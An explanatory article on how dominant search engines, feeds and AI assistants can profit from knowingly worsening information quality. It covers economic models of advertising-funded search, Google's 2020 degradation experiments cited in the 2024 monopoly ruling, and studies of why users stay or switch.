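# Deliberate Degradation of Information by Dominant Search and AI Platforms

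## What counts as degrading information on purpose?

In 2020 Google tested what would happen to its business if it made its search results worse. The experiments suggested that even a significant drop in quality would cost the company little revenue. Judge Amit Mehta cited that finding in his 2024 ruling that Google held an illegal monopoly in web search.

Most people now get most of the information they look for through a few companies. Search engines rank web pages, social networks choose which posts appear in a feed, and AI assistants (chatbots and answer engines) reply in their own words, with or without links to sources. All are platforms, businesses that bring together separate groups such as readers, publishers and advertisers. A dominant platform can sometimes gain by giving people worse information than it could.

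Strategic degradation means that people at a company knowingly make information on its platform worse, or leave it worse, than the platform could provide at similar cost, because the worse version serves the company's own aims. A case must meet every part of this definition.

### Bad information with other causes

Plenty of bad information falls outside the definition. If an engineer changes a ranking formula and good pages sink without anyone at the company noticing, that is an error, because nobody knows about the problem. It can become strategic degradation if staff later discover the fault, see that advertising revenue has risen, and leave it in place for that reason.

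Cutting quality only to save money does not count, because the definition requires the better and worse versions to cost about the same. Web search is expensive to run. In 2024, Google handled about 8.5 billion queries a day, 15 percent of them new to it, and had to keep re-scanning the web to answer them (Sanderson, 2024, *A US judge just called Google the 'highest quality search engine'*). A company that scans less often because scanning costs a lot is making an ordinary business trade-off. The similar-cost condition is the least precise part of the definition, since nobody has fixed how close two costs must be to count as similar. One workable reading is that cost-cutting becomes strategic when it saves little relative to the quality lost, and the company does it because users will not notice or will not leave.

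Search engines can also lose to spammers, who study the ranking rules and build pages to exploit them. Sanderson, a professor of information retrieval, cites a German study of product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. The study found a lot of spam and other low-quality content among the top results. Updates to the rankings, especially Google's, helped for a while, and then the spam came back. DuckDuckGo takes its ordinary web results largely from Bing, so the study covers only two independent engines. The presence of the problem at both Google and Bing suggests that spam is hard to keep out, more than that one company chose to allow it. But both companies earn money from search advertising, so they could share a motive as well as a difficulty.

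Deliberate degradation is hardest to distinguish from honest disagreement about quality, because most queries have no single correct list of results. In *Speech Engines Goes Gold* (2014), the law professor James Grimmelmann proposed a test that doesn't require one. He treats a search engine as an adviser to its users. Regulators should leave an adviser's unusual opinions alone, but they may act against dishonesty, which he defines as returning results the engine "itself thinks are less relevant to users than others it knows of". Because the test relies on the company's own judgment, no court has to decide which hotel page should rank first. However, the decisive evidence is inside the company, in its measurements and messages, and a company that avoids measuring leaves little to find.

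Strategic degradation is also narrower than "enshittification", a word many people now use for the decline of online services. Cory Doctorow's *Tiktok's enshittification* (2023) describes a life cycle in which platforms first treat users well, then exploit them for the benefit of business customers, and finally exploit the business customers too. The term covers sellers' fees, advertising prices and barriers to leaving, none of which necessarily makes information worse.

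### Three forms

A platform can actively make its results worse. It might rank weaker matches above stronger ones, or push organic results (unpaid results ranked by estimated relevance) further down the page to make room for sponsored results, which appear because an advertiser paid for the placement or the click. Such changes usually leave traces because people proposed, tested, and approved them.

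Withholding content is different because the remaining results may still be good. The platform has relevant material, or could easily get it, but doesn't show it or shows it to fewer people. Doctorow alleges that Facebook cut traffic to news publishers that posted only excerpts with links to their own sites, to push them into supplying full articles inside Facebook. Withholding is often easy to see from outside because the publisher notices at once, so the dispute is about the platform's reason. It may be obeying a law, avoiding a licence fee it thinks is too high, or applying pressure.

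Tolerating bad content involves no new act. The platform knows about spam, fraudulent advertisements or false answers, has an affordable way to reduce them, and leaves them up because they make money or because removing them would hurt some other goal. From outside, this looks the same as failing to keep up with spammers. Only evidence about what the company knew and which remedies it rejected can distinguish the two.

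### Worse in what respect, and worse than what

Information quality covers more than truth. In *Beyond accuracy*, Wang and Strong (1996) asked people who used data in their work what they wanted from it. A first survey of 25 people in industry and 112 business students produced 179 attributes. In a second survey, 355 business-school alumni rated the importance of 118 items, and Wang and Strong grouped the ratings statistically into twenty dimensions. Accuracy ranked highest, but respondents also rated 99 of the 118 items at or above the middle of the importance scale. This breadth fits the definition Wang and Strong had started from, "fitness for use", which they took from the general literature on quality and which means that data are good when they suit the person's task.

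Those respondents were thinking of company databases, so the list needs trimming and adapting for search engines, feeds and AI assistants. Six dimensions cover most of what a platform can degrade.

| Dimension | What it means for the user | One way to worsen it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The results fit what the user was looking for | Rank weaker matches above stronger ones |
| Accuracy | The statements are true | Keep showing an answer that staff know to be false |
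| Completeness | Nothing important is missing | Drop a publisher or a whole class of sources |
| Freshness | The information is up to date | Re-scan the web less often |
| Speed | The answer or page arrives quickly | Delay links to a rival's site |
| Independence from payment | Money does not decide what appears, or the user can see where it does | Blur the line between sponsored and organic results |

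Independence from payment matters because users are harmed when they mistake a paid position for a judgment of relevance. A sponsored result can still be just what the user wanted. Commercial favours can mislead in the same way without any advertisement. Doctorow recounts a Forbes report that TikTok employees used an internal "heating" tool to push chosen videos into millions of feeds, partly to court influencers and brands, while the company described the feed as driven by an algorithm that predicts each user's interests.

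Improving one dimension can also worsen another. A quick answer may be less complete than a slow one, and a recent page may be less reliable than an old one, so a decline in one dimension proves little until someone checks how much the platform improved the others for its users.

Whether a platform's results are worse should be judged against what it could have shown the same user, for the same query, at about the same cost. Much of the public argument uses the wrong comparison. Comparing a platform with its competitors is not enough, because a company can outdo every rival and still hold back. Judge Mehta called Google "the industry's highest quality search engine" in the same ruling that found its monopoly illegal, and Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, quickly repeated the praise. Comparing results with past results can mislead in both directions, because they can decline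 when the web itself fills with junk, and they can improve every year while falling further behind what the company is able to do.

Outsiders can rarely see that alternative. In 2026 Google warned that the quality of European search was degraded by changes it had made under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places special duties on the largest platforms. In *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*, Stanciuc (2026) pointed out that every figure behind the warning came from Google.

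### How a free platform earns its money

Google search is free to users and paid for by advertisers, who recover the cost from their own customers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, in its *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025), put yearly spending on Google search advertising in the country at more than £10 billion, from over 200,000 firms. Google handled more than 90 percent of general searches there. Economists call such a business two-sided because it draws users in with organic results and sells advertisers the chance to reach them.

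Searchers and advertisers want different things from a results page. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wrote in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers", a line that Doctorow now quotes against Google. Sanderson compared archived copies of Google's results for "hotel". In 2000 the page had two advertisements, in coloured boxes marked as sponsored links. By 2013 there were many more, still set apart in a coloured box and a separate column. By 2016 the column was gone, and the advertisements at the top looked much like the organic results beneath them. In 2024 sponsored links filled much of the screen above the organic results. Four snapshots of one commercial query cannot show how the average search changed, and a person looking for a hotel may welcome some of those advertisements.

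Google told the CMA that the relevance of its results and the usefulness, number and placement of its advertisements affect whether people use its search engine, and so whether advertisers benefit from it. On this view, Google is restrained from degrading its results because it would lose users and then advertisers. The argument is sound where users can easily switch. The CMA found that Google has substantial and entrenched market power, a finding that does not assume wrongdoing, and noted that such power can include the power to worsen quality as well as to raise prices. Because users pay nothing for search, that power would most likely appear as lower quality.

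Before 2016, most of the legal debate about search engines concerned how they might shut out rivals. Few scholars had asked whether a search engine could worsen the free side of its service while it still had rivals. *When Competition Fails to Optimize Quality* (Stucke and Ezrachi, 2016) identifies three conditions that are necessary for this to happen, but not sufficient.

### Four motives

Advertising revenue is the motive that economists have studied most closely. If the organic results answer a question well, the user has less reason to click on an advertisement. In a model by Greg Taylor (2013), this gives search engines an incentive to lower the quality of their organic results even when better results would cost nothing to provide, which clearly meets the definition of strategic degradation. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) describes a less clear case, in which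 better content costs the platform more to make. As revenue per advertisement rises, the platform gives its content to more people. This makes higher quality less profitable, because the platform has to leave part of the benefit of any improvement with its users, so it invests less in the content.

Cost saving works through cheaper computing, fewer human reviewers or a smaller index of the web, within the limits already described.

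Self-preferencing means ranking or displaying a platform's own services more favourably than rivals' services. A company that runs both a search engine and a shopping service has a motive to do this because it profits when a shopper lands on its own service, even if a competitor's page would have suited the shopper better. The company may sincerely believe that its service is better, and the result of Grimmelmann's test then depends on whether the company's own measurements support that belief.

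Bargaining leverage differs from the other three because the platform may not profit directly from the worse service, and may even lose money on it. A platform in a dispute with publishers over payment, or with a government over a planned law, can remove or reduce content to show the other side the consequences of failing to reach an agreement. A threat works only if the other side sees it, so degradation for leverage tends to happen in the open, whereas degradation for advertising revenue is most profitable when nobody notices.

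### Why users often cannot tell

A user sees one page of results and never sees the better page the platform could have shown. Economists call search an experience good, meaning that people learn its quality only by using it. Few people use more than one engine.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment with 2,354 American desktop users. When they only asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2 percent switched to Bing. When they offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58 percent accepted. These people's opinion of Bing rose by 0.6 standard deviations, and a third of them kept using it after the payments ended. Many Google users had therefore underrated a product they hardly knew. The sample was richer and better educated than the country as a whole, and the experiment did not cover mobile phones.

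For some of the people who had switched, the researchers also made Bing worse on purpose, using a browser extension that reversed the order of its organic results. These users rated both the relevance of the results and the search engine as a whole significantly lower. Yet Bing's market share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, although the data are consistent with a loss of up to 9 points. People can evidently detect a crude deterioration, but a subtler one, such as a missing source or a slightly worse order, is much harder to notice, and even dissatisfied users may stay.

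AI assistants make the judgment even harder because they show users a finished answer instead of a search engine's list of competing pages. According to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), these answers commonly make claims that their cited sources do not support, and people rely on them too heavily. The answers are supposed to save users from reading the sources, but users can catch unsupported claims only by reading them.

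## Why would a platform profit from giving worse information?

Better organic results bring a search company more visits, but they can also draw clicks away from its advertisements, so that it earns less on each visit. Economists have built several models of this conflict, which differ on where the company loses money. Most of them rest on the same comparison, which is easiest to show with a small invented example.

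### A worked example

Let q be the quality of a platform's organic results, running from 0 (useless) to 1 (the best the company can do). Higher quality costs nothing extra, so saving money cannot be the motive. Visits and revenue depend on quality like this:

- visits = 100 × (1 − e × (1 − q))
- revenue per visit = 1.5 − 0.5 × q

e measures how sensitive visits are to quality. If e is 0.4, a drop in quality from 1 to 0 reduces visits by 40 percent. Each visit earns 1 at full quality and 1.5 at zero quality, because frustrated users click on more advertisements. Profit is visits multiplied by revenue per visit, which is 100 at full quality for any value of e.

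If the company lowers quality from 1 to 0.99, revenue per visit rises by 0.5 percent. Visits fall by 0.4 percent if e is 0.4, and by 0.6 percent if e is 0.6. Lowering quality is therefore profitable only when e is below 0.5. When e is between 0.25 and 0.5, the most profitable quality is 2 − 0.5/e. When e is below 0.25, showing the worst possible results is most profitable.

| Sensitivity (e) | Most profitable quality (q) | Visits | Revenue per visit | Profit |
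|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 90 | 1.125 | 101.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 80 | 1.33 | 106.67 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 80 | 1.50 | 120 |

At e = 0.4, the company cuts quality by a quarter to raise profit by 1.25 percent. A modest fine, or a modest fear of embarrassment, would be enough to deter it. At e = 0.2, the deterrent would have to be far larger. The threshold of 0.5 depends on the revenue line assumed here and would differ for another business. In general, degradation is profitable when it raises revenue per visit by a larger percentage than it cuts visits.

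### Why better results can earn less

The example assumes that worse results earn more per visit. *Search Engines* (White 2013) gives a reason. In its model, people use a monopoly search engine both to learn about a product and to buy it. Some merchants pay for a sponsored place, while others sell the same product and appear free among the organic results. The price falls as the number of merchants of either kind rises. The engine's owner sets an advertising fee that takes all the profit of the paying merchants, and collects nothing from the rest. White assumes that better organic results bring in more unpaid merchants, either as shops or as informative pages that link to shops. Quality has no direct cost, but every improvement shifts some sales to firms that pay the engine nothing and lowers the price on the remaining sales.

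White solves a version in which a number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much an improvement in results eases a user's search. The most profitable share of unpaid merchants is γ/(1 + γ). When γ is 0.5, that share is a third, and the engine lists seven merchants, a little over two of them free. When γ is close to 0, it lists three, nearly all paying, and the product costs twice as much as when γ is 0.5. The unpaid share stays below half however much users care about quality. White stated the conclusion most directly in the 2008 draft of *Search Engines*, writing that a search engine has an incentive not to offer the best quality even when providing it costs nothing.

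The size of the incentive depends on whether the good pages also lead to sales. White gives the example of someone checking whether a cartridge fits their water filter. If a page answers the question and sells nothing, the person comes back ready to buy from an advertiser, so the search company loses nothing by showing it. A blog that also links to a shop takes the sale. White suggests that this may be one reason why Wikipedia, which carries no advertising, so often appears near the top of the results. If so, the company's interests match the user's on many queries and conflict mainly on those that lead to a purchase.

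Publishers can also cost a search company money by selling their own advertising. *In Google we trust?* (Burguet, Caminal and Ellman, 2013) models a person who searches first for something to read and later for something to buy. A reader sent to the best-matching site is more likely to notice an advertisement there and may buy through it, which removes the need for the second search. A reader sent to a poorer match is more likely to return to the search engine to shop, where a merchant pays for the click. If, for example, 24 percent of readers buy through the advertisement on a well-matched site and 12 percent on a badly matched one, sending everyone to bad matches raises the number who make a shopping search from 76 in every 100 to 88. The company has to weigh that gain against the loss of people who stop using it. As publishers get better at targeting advertisements, they become closer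 rivals to the search engine, and its motive to misdirect their readers grows.

Burguet and colleagues find a second conflict in the sponsored results. The merchant with the highest profit margin may not sell the product that suits the user best, and a search company that takes a share of merchants' profits has reason to let that merchant win sometimes. The more a company biases one kind of result, the less it gains by biasing the other.

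Both models give different results when the search company also earns money from advertising on other people's sites. Such a company recovers part of the sales it loses to organic results, so it has less reason to hold those results back. White applied this reasoning to Google's 2007 purchase of DoubleClick, an advertising firm. Burguet and colleagues reach the same conclusion when the company handles advertising for every publisher and the publishers are much alike. If it handles advertising for only some publishers, it gains by steering readers towards those publishers.

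#### Sending people the long way round

Search diversion means leading users to something other than what they were looking for because it earns the platform more. Hagiu and Jullien's *Designing a Two-Sided Platform* was inspired by Roppongi Hills, a Tokyo complex whose architects deliberately made it maze-like so that visitors would discover shops they had not come for. In the paper's model, a platform connects consumers with two stores. Every consumer prefers store 1 but would get some value from store 2. The platform earns one amount from a visit to store 1 and another from a visit to store 2, and it chooses p, the probability that a consumer finds store 1 at the first attempt. Anyone who lands in store 2 looks around there, then has to spend the same effort again to reach store 1. Lowering p produces more visits to store 2 but discourages the consumers who find searching most tiresome.

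If people's search costs are spread evenly, the platform gains from diversion whenever store 2 pays it more than store 1. For a search engine, store 1 is the organic result, which pays nothing, and store 2 is the advertiser. Suppose store 1 is worth 0.8 to a user and store 2 is worth 0.2, search costs run evenly from 0 to 1, and each visit to the advertiser earns the platform 1. Let p be the probability that the platform sends a user to store 1 first. Out of 100 people, 80 come if p is 1, but only the 20 with the lowest search costs go on to the advertiser. If p is 0.5, 60 come and 40 visit the advertiser. If p is 0, only 50 come, but all of them visit the advertiser, so the platform has three eighths fewer users than when p is 1 but earns two and a half times as much.

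The incentive weakens if the platform earns something from every visitor, since each lost user then costs it more. It also depends on how advertisers pay. With store prices fixed, Hagiu and Jullien find that a platform paid by the click degrades search more readily than one paid a share of sales, because it earns the full fee even when a diverted shopper clicks and buys nothing. They also find that some diversion can increase the total gains from trade, because people deciding whether to search ignore the profit that stores would make from them. In the paper's basic model, though, consumers always do better when p is higher.

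#### Letting in weaker advertisers

A search company can also lower the quality of its sponsored results by charging less per click. *A Simple Model of Search Engine Pricing* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2010) describes a market in which firms differ in relevance, meaning the chance that a given user wants the kind of thing they sell. The search company sets one price per click. A high price keeps out all but the most relevant firms, because only they turn enough clicks into sales to afford it. A low price also lets in less relevant firms, so users have to click more often to find what they want. Because searching further is then less rewarding, every firm can charge more for its product.

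Suppose that one firm in ten suits every user and the rest suit only half of them. Under the formulas of Eliaz and Spiegler, a search company that admits every firm charges about 9 percent less per click but gets about 35 percent more clicks, raising its revenue by about 23 percent. Product prices rise by about 35 percent. If half the firms suited everyone, admitting every firm would cut revenue by about 23 percent. It raises revenue only when the best firms make up less than roughly a quarter of the total. An influx of excellent firms lowers the most that the search company can earn, because they compete with one another and users find what they need sooner.

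### Selling a worse version

Companies that charge their customers can also profit by selling a worse version of a product alongside the good one. Deneckere and McAfee's 1996 work on "damaged goods" concerns a firm that spends money to produce the inferior version. Suppose that 100 customers would pay 10 for a product, another 100 would pay 4, and the product costs nothing to make. The firm earns 1,000 by selling at 10 to the first group, or 800 by selling at 4 to everyone. Now suppose it spends 0.5 apiece to spoil some units, so that a spoiled unit is worth 5 to the first group and 3.5 to the second. It sells the spoiled version at 3.5 and cuts the price of the good one to 8.5, since otherwise the first group would buy the spoiled version too. It earns 850 from the good version and 300 from the spoiled one after the cost of spoiling, for a total of 1,150. The first group pays less than before,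 and the second group gets a product when it would otherwise have bought nothing.

This defense does not work for a search engine that is free for everyone, because it has no better version to sell to keen users, and its worse results do not bring in anyone whom the good ones kept out. The defense does apply where a platform sells subscriptions alongside a free or cheap service. Hagiu and Jullien analyze such a case, in which a platform offers an expensive service that finds the preferred store at once and a cheaper one that sometimes diverts people.

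*Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* studies platforms that earn revenue from both subscriptions and advertising, such as Netflix and newspapers. It finds that higher advertising revenue lowers investment in content, and illustrates this with a numerical example involving one item. The platform spends 0.1 × q² to give the item a quality of q. It earns a fixed amount of advertising revenue from each person who receives the item, and can also charge a price. The value people place on quality is spread evenly from none to full.

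With no advertising, the platform sells to the half of the public that cares more about quality and chooses a quality of 1.25. As advertising revenue rises, the platform cuts its price to reach people who care less about quality, and so has less to gain from improving the item. When each user brings in about 0.37 of advertising revenue, two thirds of the public receive the item and its quality falls to 1.11. Just above that level, the most profitable plan abruptly becomes to invest nothing in quality, give the item to everyone free and earn money only from advertising. More generally, the model predicts that quality is highest on platforms that rely on subscriptions alone, lower on those that combine subscriptions and advertising, and lowest on those that rely on advertising alone.

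These predictions are open to dispute. Better content may hold people's attention and make the advertisements beside it more valuable, and when the model includes this effect, quality can rise with advertising revenue. Choi and Jeon, in a 2023 model where all consumers are alike, found that mixed platforms tend to favour consumers. Their result differs because a platform with identical customers has no reason to offer several versions, so it never has to reduce the value of one to protect the price of another. Lower quality also does not necessarily leave users worse off overall, since more of them get access.

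### What makes users leave

The outcome of the worked example depended on e, which in practice combines several things. Users have to notice that the results have become worse, have another service worth going to, and take the trouble to switch. Staying takes no effort when a phone or browser comes with a search engine already set up, and habit has much the same effect. Burguet and colleagues accept that a rival may be only a click away, but list small switching costs, habit and delays in detecting lower quality among the reasons why that may not restrain a dominant engine. Google's 2020 experiments are directly relevant to measuring how large e is for the company.

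Only people close to leaving affect e. White shows that a monopoly search company sets quality to suit the user for whom searching is barely worthwhile, and ignores how much everyone else would benefit from an improvement. If the users close to leaving are novices, experts can get much worse results than they want without leaving. But when the users close to leaving care more about quality than the average user does, the company provides more of it than would be best for society.

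In all four models of advertising-funded search described so far, users know how good the service is before they choose it. They use a monopolist's degraded service because it is still better than none, so the monopolist does not need to deceive anyone. Users' ignorance of quality starts to matter when there are competitors, because competition can keep a company from degrading its service only if users can tell which service is better.

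Roughly, e is the share of users who notice a decline times the share of those who then leave. Extra rivals raise only the second share. If 40 percent of users notice, e is only 0.4 even when good rivals and easy switching lead all of them to leave, and the company still does best with quality at 0.75. If 75 percent notice, e passes 0.5 once more than two thirds of them leave.

This is why Stucke and Ezrachi doubt that the presence of other search engines is enough to protect users. Their analysis starts with network effects, which make a service better or more attractive as more people use it, and also draws on status quo bias, people's tendency to stay with what they have. In *The Curious Case of Competition and Quality* (2015), they observed that competition authorities accept that quality can matter as much as price, but struggle to identify and measure the aspects of it that consumers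 care about. The authorities fall back on rules of thumb that often work well but not in every market, such as the belief that more competitors bring better quality.

Formal models of competition mostly support this caution. Eliaz and Spiegler find that two competing search engines would each admit only the most relevant advertisers, the best outcome for users. But this result assumes that users correctly predict how relevant each engine's advertisers are and all go to the better one, so an engine with slightly less relevant advertisers loses almost all users. Wolitzky (2026), in *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*, studies sellers who compete on quality at fixed prices while buyers see only imperfect signs of it. Adding sellers makes buyers more willing to accept an offer, but quality stays the same. Free search, with its price fixed at zero, resembles that market more than one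 with perfectly informed customers.

Loyalty has a similar effect. In *Search Quality and Revenue Cannibalization by Competing Search Engines*, Taylor (2013) finds that if some users are loyal, quality has a ceiling, however good the technology becomes.

Competition may also fail to pass improvements on to users. Garcia (2023), in *Search Engine Competition*, models two engines that can make their organic results harder to use so that more people buy through sponsored ones. The more similar users think the engines are, the less either company does this. But when competition is moderate, an engine that gets better at weeding out poor matches can cancel out the whole improvement by obstructing its users more than its rival does. It keeps the same number of users and earns more, while its users are no better off. Users do gain when an engine gets better at finding excellent matches, because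 the weaker company then has to obstruct its own users less to keep them.

### What the models leave out

None of these models covers a platform that withholds news to win a negotiation and may accept losing revenue to do so. Even for advertising, they simplify some of the forces most likely to restrain a company.

Concern for reputation may limit how far a platform degrades its results. In Hagiu and Jullien (2013), *Search Diversion and Platform Competition*, the platform announces how much it will divert users and keeps to it. They point out that without this commitment, the platform could always earn more by diverting users further once they had arrived, so everyone would expect the maximum diversion and get it. A real company would therefore need some reason to keep its promise, but the model simply assumes that it does. Eliaz and Spiegler's model has a similar gap. It implies that a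 search company free to slow down its servers or add irrelevant links to its results would do so until users gained nothing from searching. They add that concern for reputation may prevent this in reality, but they do not model how strong that concern is. It probably does little to prevent small changes in ranking, which few users would notice.

Most of the models also treat the decision to use a platform as a single choice, so they capture little of how users learn over time. People may take months to realise that a service has declined, and longer to find another and recommend it to friends. In the worked example, a company might run a short test, measure e at 0.4 and cut quality to 0.75, expecting a profit of 101.25. If e then rises to 0.6 over the following years, the same quality earns only 95.6, less than the 100 it started with. A short experiment can therefore make degradation look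 more profitable than it is. It can also make degradation look less profitable than it is, since people who have grown used to poor results may forget what good ones were like, and e would then fall.

In a longer-running version of Garcia's model, search engines also learn from their users, so having more users now gives an engine a better algorithm later. This makes both companies compete harder for current users, which improves quality. If what they learn goes out of date quickly, the weaker engine eventually catches up. If it lasts, the leader pulls further ahead until it effectively has the market to itself, and users end up dissatisfied.

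Finally, most of the models assume a fixed number of platforms. Where entry is easy, the fear of losing unhappy users to a newcomer could keep a company from degrading its results. Entry is hard in search, because a newcomer needs an index of the web, a great deal of data about users and some way around the default search engines on people's devices. Garcia thought in 2023 that the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft's Bing might lead to a more fragmented market.

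Even a successful new competitor may not reduce diversion. Hagiu and Jullien compare a monopoly platform with two competing ones and find that the result depends on how different the two seem to users. If they seem very different, each behaves like a local monopoly and diverts people as much as before. If they seem moderately different, both divert people more than the monopolist did, because users are harder to win and each platform tries to earn more from those it has. Diversion falls below the monopoly level only when users see the two as close substitutes.

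## Could Google make search worse without losing money, and did it?

Only a search company can measure how much money it would lose by making its results worse, and Google did so in 2020. In an experiment lasting about three months, its engineers deliberately weakened large parts of the ranking system, including Synonyms and Navboost, which uses earlier users' clicks. Judge Mehta described the outcome in his ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024).

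The engineers' changes lowered search quality by one point on the IS score, Google's internal measure based on human raters' judgments of results. Pandu Nayak, a Google search executive, testified that removing Wikipedia from Google's index completely would lower the score by about half a point, so the engineers' changes reduced quality by roughly twice as much. Global search revenue fell by between 0.66 and 0.99 percent. Mehta treated the small revenue loss as direct evidence of monopoly power.

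### How much is one percent?

Google's search advertising brought in more than $146 billion in 2021. At that level, a one-point drop in quality would cost the company roughly $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year. If a one-point gain would bring in about as much, Google could spend up to about $1 billion a year to achieve it and still come out ahead. For comparison, one document in the trial record put the research budget of a world-class search engine at $2 billion to $4 billion a year or more. Google therefore has a real incentive to keep its results good, even though the loss would be a small percentage of its search advertising revenue.

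Mehta found as fact that Google's revenue loss was small, but he later wrote in his legal analysis that a Google study showed the company "would not lose search revenue" from a significant cut in quality. The factual finding is more accurate, because revenue did fall.

The fall means that Google had no advertising motive for this particular change. If frustrated users clicked on more advertisements, as in the economists' models, the gain was smaller than the loss from people searching less. But the engineers weakened the ranking in general, and White's model suggests that the motive is strongest for queries that lead to a purchase. Google could have gained on shopping queries while losing more on everything else.

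A small loss also has more than one explanation. Users may be captive, which is how Mehta read it. Or Google may already have been close to its most profitable level of quality, where a small change either way barely affects revenue. In the worked example, the company with an e of 0.4 earned most at a quality of 0.75, and cutting quality to 0.65 would lower its profit by only 0.2 percent. A company that had already degraded its results as far as was profitable would therefore see only a tiny loss from a further cut. A company in a competitive market could see the same if it had improved its results until the next improvement cost more than it earned. Running the same test on a smaller rival would help separate these cases. If Bing lost far more from an equal drop in quality, captive users would be the likelier reason for Google's small loss.

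The result is not a reliable guide to much larger drops. If the loss grew in proportion, a ten-point drop would cost Google between 7 and 10 percent of its search revenue, but Nayak warned the court that there could be points beyond which "you might actually lose a lot more traffic". That is plausible, since people may put up with slightly worse results for years but leave a search engine that has plainly stopped working.

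Mehta supported his reading with an admission by Google. The company accepts that people will look elsewhere if it does not meet their needs, but when it considers a change to search, it does not ask whether users will go to any specific competitor. Mehta took this to mean that Google changes its product without worrying that users might leave. The admission does not go that far, because a company can worry about losing users without working out where they would go, and it has less need to work that out if it measures how usage responds to each change.

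### An engineer's objection

Ryan Moulton, who has worked on Google's ranking for more than 18 years, set up the experiments. In May 2025 he criticised the court's use of them in posts on X, which Search Engine Roundtable collected. He wrote that the judge had mistaken a big number for a small one, and that people attempt fewer tasks when results are worse and more when they are better.

He also objected to the arithmetic. The government's case compared a change in the IS score with a change in usage. Both measures, he said, are extremely noisy, so the comparison understates how much quality matters. This is standard statistical reasoning, since a measure of quality with a lot of random error records some changes that never happened, and users cannot respond to those. The objection is strong where analysts compare many small changes, but weaker for a single experiment in which engineers switched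 off important parts of the ranking and knew that the results had got worse. Even there, the IS score could misstate by how much.

Moulton can speak about usage but not about the figures that Mehta relied on. Google keeps its search staff apart from its advertising staff, and he wrote that he never learned how the experiments affected advertising revenue. He was also defending his own work and his employer, and he was not under oath.

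Moulton found it perverse for a court to treat tests Google ran to improve its search engine as proof that Google has no reason to improve it. But the reason for running a test does not change what the result implies, and a company that cares about quality can still learn from a test that it could get away with less.

### More queries at first, fewer visits later

Moulton referred to tasks rather than searches. A task is something the user wants to get done, such as finding a phone number, and it may take one query or five. If results get worse, people can attempt fewer tasks but type more queries.

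The number of queries can be a misleading measure of search quality. During an experiment at Microsoft's Bing, a bug caused some users to see very poor results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. The researchers, all at Microsoft, explain that users had to search again to find what they wanted, and that the advertisements looked more relevant beside worse results. The second effect seems to have been larger, since 10 percent more queries and 30 percent more revenue mean that each query earned about 18 percent more.

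Both numbers were among the top goals that Microsoft's executives had set for Bing. If short experiments were a good guide to those goals, the researchers remark, "we would intentionally degrade quality to raise query share and revenue". To avoid this trap, they split the monthly number of queries into three parts:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

Kohavi and colleagues recommend judging changes to a search engine mainly by sessions per user, and never by revenue alone. A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Satisfied people come back more often and so have more sessions, but more queries per session may only mean that people are struggling. The number of users is not a useful measure in an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people take part.

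They call the gains from the bug short-term, like those of a shop that raises its prices and later loses its customers, but they offer no measurements of Bing users leaving. The argument is also more plausible for Bing than for Google, because Bing's users had a larger and better-known competitor to switch to.

Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, measured how long users take to search less when results get worse. For 47 days in early 2011, they gave half of 2.2 million users of a large American search engine an older, less accurate ranking. Almost every query returned a different top ten, though the first few results were often the same. On the first day, users with the worse ranking typed over 2 percent more unique queries per session. Their number of sessions also rose for three days and then declined, but the difference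 did not become statistically significant until almost two weeks into the experiment. Over the whole period, these users searched on 0.3 percent fewer days than the others, and there was no sign that more of them had abandoned the search engine.

Those averages include many people who saw few bad results. Song and colleagues therefore compared about 5,000 users who first encountered one of roughly 450 badly damaged queries after the third week with similar users who had the normal ranking. The affected users typed more queries for about a week after the first bad result, then fewer. Their daily sessions fell 5 percent below the comparison group's at first and as much as 20 percent below at the worst point. Their searches also became simpler. The share of navigational queries, in which the person already knows which site they want, rose from about 40 percent before the bad results to 64 percent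 by day 40. These users seem to have stopped trusting the search engine with harder questions.

This change matters for measuring degradation because a company that counts only its users would miss most of it. Someone who still searches for "facebook" every morning counts as a user, even if they now ask medical questions elsewhere.

Google's three-month test lasted about twice as long as the Bing bug, which may help explain why it showed a loss of revenue while the bug produced a large gain. By the end of Google's test, the early rush of repeated queries would have faded. The two cases differ in other ways, including how much the results had worsened and how likely each company's users were to leave. Three months is still too short to capture people who change search engines only when they buy a new phone.

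#### Adding more advertisements

A company can also make its results page worse by adding advertisements, without changing the ranking. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, tested this on an Android app store with more than 70 percent of its market in an Asian country. For 66 days, more than five million people saw between one and six sponsored results above the organic ones. Revenue per user was 43 percent higher with six than with one. With more advertisements, people searched up to 3 percent more, probably because they found it harder to get what they wanted, and installed up to 5 percent fewer apps. Daily engagement fell by up to 2.2 percent, and the decline grew over time among those who saw four or more advertisements per search.

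An app store is a special case because nearly every search there is a step towards an installation, but the result still illustrates the trade-off a dominant platform can face. The percentage rise in revenue was many times the percentage fall in engagement, so a manager who looked only at these 66 days would choose six advertisements. The worsening trend suggests the trade-off would become less favourable later, though it would have to change a lot to cancel a gain of 43 percent.

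The extra advertisements brought in no revenue on queries where few people installed the advertised app. The researchers used this finding to build a system that chooses the number of advertisements for each query. In a 22-day trial on more than 22 million users, it earned as much as showing five every time and produced about 3 percent more installations. The system weighs revenue against installations, so someone at the company has to specify how much worse a result for users, measured in lost installations, it will accept for a given amount of revenue.

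### Why dissatisfied users stay

Allcott and colleagues studied why people stay with Google, and their findings help to explain the small loss that Google measured. Offering Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share among them to 31 percent, while offering $25 raised it only to 74 percent. Many Google users would therefore switch for almost nothing, but a sizeable minority strongly prefer Google.

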